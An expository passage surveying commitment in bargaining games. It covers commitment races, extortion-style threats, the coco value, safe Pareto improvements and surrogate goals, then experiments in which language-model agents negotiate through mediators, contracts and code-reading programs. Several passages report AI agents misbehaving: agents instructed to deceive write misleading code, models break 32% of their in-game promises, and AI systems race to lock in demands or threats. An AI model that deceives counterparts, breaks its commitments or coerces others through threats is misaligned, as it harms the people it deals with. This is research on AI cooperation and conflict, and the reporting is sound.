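Commitments also made agreement more likely. By the final rounds, the estimated probability of agreement was higher than in the basic version, by 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and by 26 points when both could. Responders earned about €2.30 to €2.40 more, while proposers earned about the same as before.

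These results show that people can avoid incompatible commitments even when both sides gain from making demands. The conditions were favourable, though, since the commitments always held, the sum was known, and an equal split was easy to find. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities explain the moderate demands. Bargainers who lack these motives, or who disagree about what counts as equal, might not do as well.

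### Commitment races

When nobody controls the order of moves, both sides may rush to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can trap "consequentialists", by which he means agents who don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will give in to an earlier commitment even if the other party made it maliciously to limit the agent's choices.

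In fight-or-relinquish, suppose Column has irrevocably committed to a target worth 2.1 to Row and 7.9 to Column. A consequentialist Row who sees this will accept, because fighting is worth only 2 to Row. Column therefore gains by committing early, and Row would gain by committing even earlier. If both race to commit first, they have little time to find out what the other side has done or to consider the consequences. Kokotajlo suggests that people who build AI systems and let them modify themselves may be creating such a race.

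The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because verifying a commitment takes time, both systems may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two demands clash, but the other could then safely demand more. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional demand, even though both can make conditional ones.

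One proposed solution to commitment races is to make one's own commitment before predicting the other side's. The other side then can't gain by committing early to influence that choice. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on this argument (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the narrower claim that a small overlap between the two sides' demands need not escalate into disaster.

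Another way to discourage haste is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time. Suppose Row considers (5, 5) fair and Column has committed to (2, 8). If Row accepts with a probability slightly below ½, Column expects slightly less than ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5, and would have done better by demanding (5, 5). If Column demands (4, 6) instead, Row can accept almost ¾ of the time and still leave Column with less than 5. A small disagreement about fairness then leads to a fight about a quarter of the time, instead of every time. But this policy is also a commitment, and it deters Column only if Column knows about it before making the demand.

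### Commitments as threats

Conditional commitments make it possible to enforce promises, but they can enforce threats in the same way. Suppose Row owns a barn and Column could burn it down, which would cost Row 5 and Column 1. Row can also pay Column 4:

| | Column refrains | Column burns the barn |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the money** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **Row pays** | −4, 4 | −9, 3 |

Without commitments, Row keeps the money and Column leaves the barn alone, because each does better that way whatever the other does. With the universal device space, there is also an equilibrium in which both name "Row pays and Column refrains" as their target and Column's fall-back action is to burn the barn. Row pays because paying gives −4 and refusing gives at best −5.

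This extortion satisfies the conditions of the commitment folk theorem because the device space is voluntary and Row gets more than the minmax payoff of −5. A player's minmax payoff can be much lower than what the player would get if nobody could commit, so the right to decline a commitment does not protect players against threats.

Row could try to commit first to never paying. If Column knows this in time, the threat is pointless and both players get 0. But if Column has already committed to the threat, the barn burns, Row gets −5 and Column gets −1. Committing to resist threats can therefore prevent extortion, but it can also lead to the outcome both players want to avoid.

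### The coco value

If bargainers agreed in advance on a standard for dividing the gains, they would have less reason to race or threaten. Adam and Ehud Kalai, who proved the commitment folk theorem with Lehrer and Samet, proposed one such standard, the coco (short for "cooperative-competitive") value, in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013). It applies to two-player games in which the players can pay each other in the same units as their payoffs.

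The coco value splits a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. Let *M* be the highest total payoff in any cell of the table. Let *v* be the minmax payoff to Row in a new game in which Row receives (u₁ − u₂)/2 and Column receives the negative of that. The players' coco values are then

Row: *M*/2 + *v*  Column: *M*/2 − *v*.

Each player gets half of the best total, adjusted for how well Row can do relative to Column when they oppose each other. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which Row does slightly better than Column if both defect:

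| Outcome | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Total | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Only Row defects | 4, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2, 1 | 3 | ½ |

The highest total is 6, so *M*/2 is 3. In the game of pure conflict, Row wants the number in the last column to be as high as possible and Column wants it as low as possible. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does (2 instead of 0, or ½ instead of −2). Column then does best by defecting too, so *v* is ½. The coco value is (3.5, 2.5), which the players reach by both cooperating and Column paying Row ½. Each ends up with 1.5 more than if both had defected.

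In fight-or-relinquish, the coco value is (5, 5). One player takes the prize and pays the other 5, so they don't need a lottery.

The method depends heavily on having a common unit of payoff. Suppose we measure Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma in units half as large, so that Row's numbers double. Row's preferences stay the same, but the coco value becomes (6, 3), or (3, 3) in the old units, and Column no longer pays anything. Sums of money have an obvious common unit, but if one player wants money and the other wants to protect a forest, someone has to decide how to compare their payoffs, and the players may disagree about that instead.

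The coco value also rewards threats. In the barn example, the best total is 0, but in the game of pure conflict Row's best move is to keep the money and Column's is to burn the barn, so *v* is (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. The coco value is therefore (−2, 2), and Row pays 2 to Column to leave the barn alone. Row may reasonably reject a standard that rewards Column for being able to burn the barn.

### Safe Pareto improvements

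Bargainers who cannot agree on a standard may still be able to agree to make conflict less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes to a game that leave nobody worse off, however the original conflict would have turned out. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each country appoints a commission, which decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert:

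| | Armed, demands | Armed, refrains | Unarmed, demands | Unarmed, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army strictly dominates not raising one, so both commissions will raise one. What happens next is uncertain, because each country would like to demand the desert while the other refrains, but if both demand it, they fight a war and each loses 3.

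The two parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will do. They instruct the commissions to stay unarmed and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. The commissions then act on the same payoffs as in the armed game. If they would have chosen war before, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome has the same payoffs as before.

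If war would have broken out with probability *w*, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff by 4*w*. In the armed game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each commission demands the desert with probability ¼, so *w* is 1/16 and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know or agree on *w*.

Aliceland and Bobbesia need conditional commitments because Bobbesia would invade if only Aliceland disarmed. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other parliament has given matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs with such conditions can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided that each player would have got at least its minmax payoff without the improvement.

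The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose strictly dominated actions, and removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way, whatever the actions are called. The second assumption can fail because the names of actions sometimes influence people. If both commissions would have refrained with armies, but one demands the desert without them, the other country gets 0 instead of 1.

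Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting the representatives play on paper and having the original players decide what each result means. Sauerberg and Oesterheld build on this with a version of chicken in which two drivers each dare or swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and each gets −9. The drivers agree to write down their choices but actually both swerve. They then pay each other so that each ends up with what the written choices would have given them.

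If both wrote "dare", they must give away 24 in total to end up with −9 each. Before they write anything, they sell an outsider the right to receive this 24. An outsider who thinks each driver will dare with probability 1/6 puts the chance that both dare at 1/36, and so will pay up to 24/36, or ⅔. The drivers split the price, so each gets ⅓ more than in the original game, whatever they write. They never crash, but they still have the same reasons to be careful. The outsider must have no influence on what they write.

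### Redirecting a threat

Caspar Oesterheld had an earlier version of this idea in 2016. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. An agent adopts a new goal so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent really cares about.

In the barn example, Row could let a device handle all demands and give it the goal of protecting a worthless shed. The device is slightly more likely to pay to save the shed than to save the barn, so Column does better by threatening the shed. If the device does not pay and Column carries out the threat, Row loses nothing instead of 5. Column's chances of getting the money are no worse than they would be without the device.

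Column will go along with this only if the device is as willing to pay to protect the shed as to protect the barn. If Row sets the device's bargaining policy before giving it the surrogate goal, Row knows that only a shed will be at stake and may instruct the device never to pay. Column would then go back to threatening the barn. If the device instead gets the goal first and then sets the policy itself, it has a reason to take threats to the shed seriously. The Center therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

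### Renegotiation programs

Safe Pareto improvements raise their own selection problem, because a game may have several and the players may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made these improvements much more common in randomly generated games, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution. In its example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. There are three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each person. Not meeting is worth 0 to both.

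Each person submits a program that can read the other's code. If each thinks the other's program will probably accept a firm demand, both may submit programs that always demand the slot their own side prefers. Then they don't meet, and both get 0. Each person made the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

A renegotiation program keeps its original demand and adds a second stage. If both programs are of this type, each computes the result if both keep their demands. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep their demands. In the example, they might both propose slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

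The programs could still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The first person's program can safely add every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first person at least 1. The second person's program does the reverse. These sets have only slot 3 in common, so the two people are sure to meet.

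The first program offers the second person exactly 1 because that is what they would get by accepting slot 1, so they gain nothing by provoking a clash. If the program always offered a lottery worth 2 to each person after a clash, the second person would do better by refusing slot 1.

In general, the method guarantees each player their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never does worse by switching to a program that helps provide this guarantee. They also show that this guarantee can't be improved in general, because players with plausible beliefs may fail to agree on anything better.

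The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is destructive. It doesn't help in fight-or-relinquish, where a player's lowest efficient payoff is the 0 from relinquishing the prize. Two players who clash over (8, 2) and (2, 8) already get 2 each, so the method doesn't ensure that they recover any of the 6 they jointly lose by clashing.

### What the players must believe

The proof restricts what players believe, though it doesn't require them to predict each other correctly. First, they must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if the other program doesn't take part, it will treat a renegotiation program just as it would have treated the original demand. Second, they must be certain that if they add the outcomes described above to their set, any response by the other program will only add outcomes of the same kind. The proof also assumes that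 players who are indifferent choose to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider these beliefs plausible because the additional outcomes give the other side no reason to be tougher. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where they did this work, lists several objections in its agenda. An agent might not look at the details of the other's program and might bargain harder against anyone willing to renegotiate. The programs in the paper also offer their fallback even to an opponent who renegotiates more aggressively, so that opponent has little to lose. The Center thinks that attaching a condition to the offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it.

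Verification is another difficulty. Each player must be able to check how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances, not only what it does in this case. Otherwise, a player who agrees to make conflict less harmful can't tell whether the other side has raised its demands as a result.

In the desert example, suppose Aliceland's parliament knows there will be no war. It would then like its commission to demand the desert every time, because an unarmed clash is really worth 1 to Aliceland and refraining is worth at most 1. A Bobbesian commission that still treats a clash as −3 would refrain, and Bobbesia would get 0. Bobbesia should therefore accept the arrangement only if it can see that Aliceland's commission fears a clash as much as it would fear war.

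Researchers haven't settled what such a check should establish. One possible condition is that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part. A stricter one is that the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known all along that the other side would refuse. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known of the refusal all along, meets only the first condition.

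Caspar Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic gap in the argument. A safe Pareto improvement is better than a particular default, such as letting the commissions play the armed game as they see fit, but it may not be better than every alternative. For example, Aliceland might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert with an army, and hope that Bobbesia backs down. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any program as the starting point, but their result then depends on their assumptions about beliefs.

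Even if these objections have answers, an agent that has already made an unconditional commitment may be unable to use a safe Pareto improvement. A developer could also rule one out by accident. For example, forbidding an AI system to ever change its goals would exclude surrogate goals. The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives.

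## Experiments with AI agents

The commitment folk theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but it gives no reason to expect players to find them. Several recent experiments test whether AI agents do. The experimenters' software enforces the commitments, so the experiments test only whether agents can think of a good commitment and whether they accept one that someone else proposes.

### Learning to propose and accept

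In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents learn by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour towards whatever has earned them more. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each accepts or rejects the whole set.
3. If everyone has accepted, the agents must carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each chooses an action freely.

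An agent that accepts is bound only if all the others accept too. The procedure therefore works much like the universal device space, with the set of proposals as the target and the free choice as the fall-back action. The procedure is easier to use, because the agents see the proposals before they commit and don't have to guess which target the others will name. But a proposal is a definite action, so the agents can't agree on a lottery.

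The first test was a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the cap game, each lowered by 3. The agents learned to propose mutual cooperation, to accept it, and to defect when there was no agreement. They also learned to reject the proposals if the other agent proposed to defect while they cooperated, so an opponent that always proposes to defect can't exploit them.

Agents trained under other arrangements did worse in the same game:

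- Agents with no means of commitment ended up defecting.
- Agents that could agree on payments to each other also ended up defecting, because they never found a contract that both would accept.
- Agents that could delegate to a mediator came second. The mediator was itself a learning program that tried to raise the total payoff. When it also had to make delegation worthwhile for each agent, training settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

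Another test resembles fight-or-relinquish. If one agent yields and the other doesn't, the first gets −1 and the second gets 2. If both yield or neither does, both get 0. No pair of definite actions gives both agents more than 0, so they had nothing to agree on in a single round. Once they could commit to plans covering several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. An even lottery over who yields would have given them the same expected payoff in a single round.

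The agents also played a public goods game in groups of two, three, five and ten. If one agent rejects the joint plan, nobody is bound by it, as under the all-or-nothing rule. The agents still agreed on a plan more than 99% of the time, even in groups of ten.

However, this version of the training penalized agents for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than no agreement would. The penalty helps agents find good agreements, but it also makes each agent's proposals depend on the others' payoffs, so the result is weaker evidence about what purely selfish learners would do.

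### Mediators and contracts designed by language models

Agents trained in this way can play only the game they have practised, but a language model can read the description of a new game and play it immediately. Researchers can therefore compare several means of commitment using the same agents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoopEval* with six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points, matched the models in every combination, and collected over 50,000 decisions.

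There were four base games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had exactly the payoffs of the cap game.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the seller who named it and minus $2 for the other. If the prices are equal, both simply receive that price. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.
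- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute 1 point. A contribution gives half a point to everyone, including the contributor.

In the versions with mediators or contracts, each model first proposed one and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. In the mediator version, each model then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator, whose plan depended on how many players delegated. In the contract version, the winning contract set payments between players based on their actions, and it took effect only if every player accepted it.

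For comparison, the models also played the games without any mechanism, and repeatedly against the same opponent with an 80% chance of another round. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what the players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediators | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
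| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, so kindness can't explain the cooperation in the other columns. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what would be an equilibrium.

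Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in these games, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used them. Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. With three players, a single refusal can undo mediated cooperation, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Models were more willing to accept contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did.

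Contracts can also redistribute payoffs. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

Pairing the models with a new partner each round and showing them that partner's record was much less effective. Average payoffs were 0.32, and only 0.23 when the record also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, perhaps because the models had trouble using the extra information.

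### Selection for higher payoffs

These averages depend on the mix of models, since a model that never delegates lowers the payoffs of the models it plays against. Tewolde and colleagues therefore simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more, starting with equal shares of the six models and continuing for 1,000 steps.

Average payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, but rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with both mediators and contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma with mediators, for example, GPT-4o would earn 1.14 points in the final population, while a model that reliably delegates earns 2. GPT-4o therefore nearly disappears, and the remaining models cooperate with each other.

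The simulation changes only the shares of six existing models and doesn't introduce new agents designed to exploit those that cooperate. It also starts from a population in which most models are willing to delegate. Universal refusal to delegate remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so if every model started out refusing, none would gain by switching alone.

The mediators in this study resemble the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. A mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone, does the same as a flexible lawyer. The contracts are further from the theory because they respond to actions and change the payoffs. They work better than the promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model because they need everyone's consent, so one player can't manipulate the other with a unilateral promise.

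All four dilemmas are small and well known. Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels, but they suspect the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in training data. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairs. Newer models have replaced most of these six. The weakest models caused much of the failure to cooperate, which suggests newer ones would do at least as well in games this simple.

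### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

In those games, a contract had to cover only a handful of possible outcomes. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer game where players could easily overlook something. Two players cross a board of sixteen squares from one corner to the opposite one, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

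Six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Both players could reach the goal with their own chips on 20 of the boards, only the red player could on 40, and neither could on the other 20.

Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average, the models failed to honour 32% of their promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

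In some versions, players could also negotiate a binding contract before the first move. Wyse and colleagues compared two ways of recording what they agreed:

- **Code.** A separate language model turned the agreement into a list stating which squares it covered and who would pay. If both players accepted the list, the software made the payments automatically. A player who couldn't make a payment got zero points for the whole game.
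- **Ordinary language.** The negotiation itself served as the contract. Before each move, the separate model read the whole conversation and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

On the boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a binding contract written in code, and only 46% with a binding contract written in ordinary language.

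Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so the terms themselves don't explain the difference. The players needed four squares, two each, so they usually had to make further deals during the game. With contracts in code, they proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with contracts in ordinary language. When models turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as the reason 74% of the time with code and 94% with ordinary language. With ordinary language, they probably overestimated how much the conversation had settled, whereas a contract in code lists exactly which squares it covers.

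On the boards where only the red player could finish alone, contracts in code raised the blue player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the red player's. A red player who reaches the goal in six moves without help scores 70 points, and can score more only if blue pays for more of red's moves than red pays for in return. But in about half of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, so red often gained little over finishing alone.

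This changed in a third version, where the players could trade points instead of chips. A contract could require a player who reached the goal to give up to 20 points to the other. On the same boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player. Red players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. The terms a contract can include therefore affect how players divide the gains, as well as whether they agree.

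As in Kalai and colleagues' example of the real estate office, a contract binds each player only if the other accepts the same terms. Once the contract is in force, its effects depend on moves on the board, not on the other player's commitments. The study is limited because five of the six models played each board only once per version, and no model played against a different one. One of the six models also interpreted all the contracts, which is another limit.

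### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write commitment devices. To make a program respond to an opponent's code, a model can either read the code and write a new program in reply, or write a program that reads the code itself at run time.

Lin and colleagues tested the first approach with OpenAI's o4-mini. Two agents took turns rewriting their programs in response to each other's code, using error messages and payoffs from trial runs. They quickly found the best outcome in three games where both players always receive the same payoff, even in one where both get 11 if they both choose the first action but −30 if one of them chooses the second instead. In a harder task, where two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together, performance fluctuated and later declined.

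None of these tasks was a social dilemma, and the method probably wouldn't produce cooperation in one. The finished programs don't read the opponent's code, so submitting one in the cap game would be the same as choosing an action, and the best action is to defect. Although the agents respond to code while writing, their programs are not commitment devices in the sense of the theorem.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested the second approach. They first checked whether language models understand such programs, using 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when random strings replaced the names in the code, so it wasn't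 just recognizing familiar names. But the question is fairly easy, since the answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator, which an agent deciding whether to defect would need to distinguish.

In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that received the opponent's code as input. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of a base game. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs, until each agent had written ten versions. The base games were the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour.

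Each agent had one of three instructions. Cooperative agents were to earn as much as possible without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents were to mislead the opponent where that helped, and selfish agents were to maximize their payoff. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some payoff to the other two kinds, but not much.

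This experiment's devices are the closest of any here to those in the theory, because each program can respond to the other's code. However, the programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and ended up similar to tit-for-tat, which needs only the opponent's earlier moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, and a base game played only once would be a better test of conditional commitment.

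Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population of cooperative, deceptive and selfish agents in which the more successful kinds spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents. In the coin game, selfish agents displaced the other two kinds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe such outcomes as approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, so it can't rule out that some other program would do better.

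### Strategies in ordinary language

Strategies may not need to be programs if a language model can interpret written descriptions of them. Glass (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 act as a judge in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. In each round, one player has an endowment of 60 and either shares it equally or takes it all. The judge reads both players' strategies and determines what the strategy of the player with the endowment requires. Each pair plays twice, with the roles swapped.

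An amount *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*) to a player, which means that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Taking is therefore worth 4.11 to the taker, and sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. Over both rounds, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Column shares | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Row takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

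Glass compared nine strategies. Mirror, which shares with a player if and only if that player would share with it, won with a score of 59.1 over all its encounters. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. The strategy that always takes could exploit only the one that always shares, because the other seven refused to share with the taker.

Mirror's rule is circular when it meets a copy of itself, as when two players each commit to matching the other. The judge resolves this by having both players share. Glass points out that this outcome comes from the judge and not the strategy, since a judge who had both players take would have followed the same instructions just as faithfully.

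Other language models seem to resolve such cases the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 on 78. But none of the nine strategies is designed to mislead the judge, as a real opponent's might be, and judges that agree about honest descriptions could all be misled by the same dishonest one.

The ranking also depends on the payoffs. If money were worth the same to rich and poor, sharing 60 would create no joint gain, because two halves would be worth as much as the whole. Glass finds that in this case, after selection, the strategy that always takes is as common as each of the three best conditional strategies. Even a small gain from sharing makes the always-take strategy rare.

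Two of the conditional strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, share with copies of themselves but take from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditionally generous players because their generosity supports exploiters, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from those players. As a result, each gets 4.11 instead of 6.87 when they meet.
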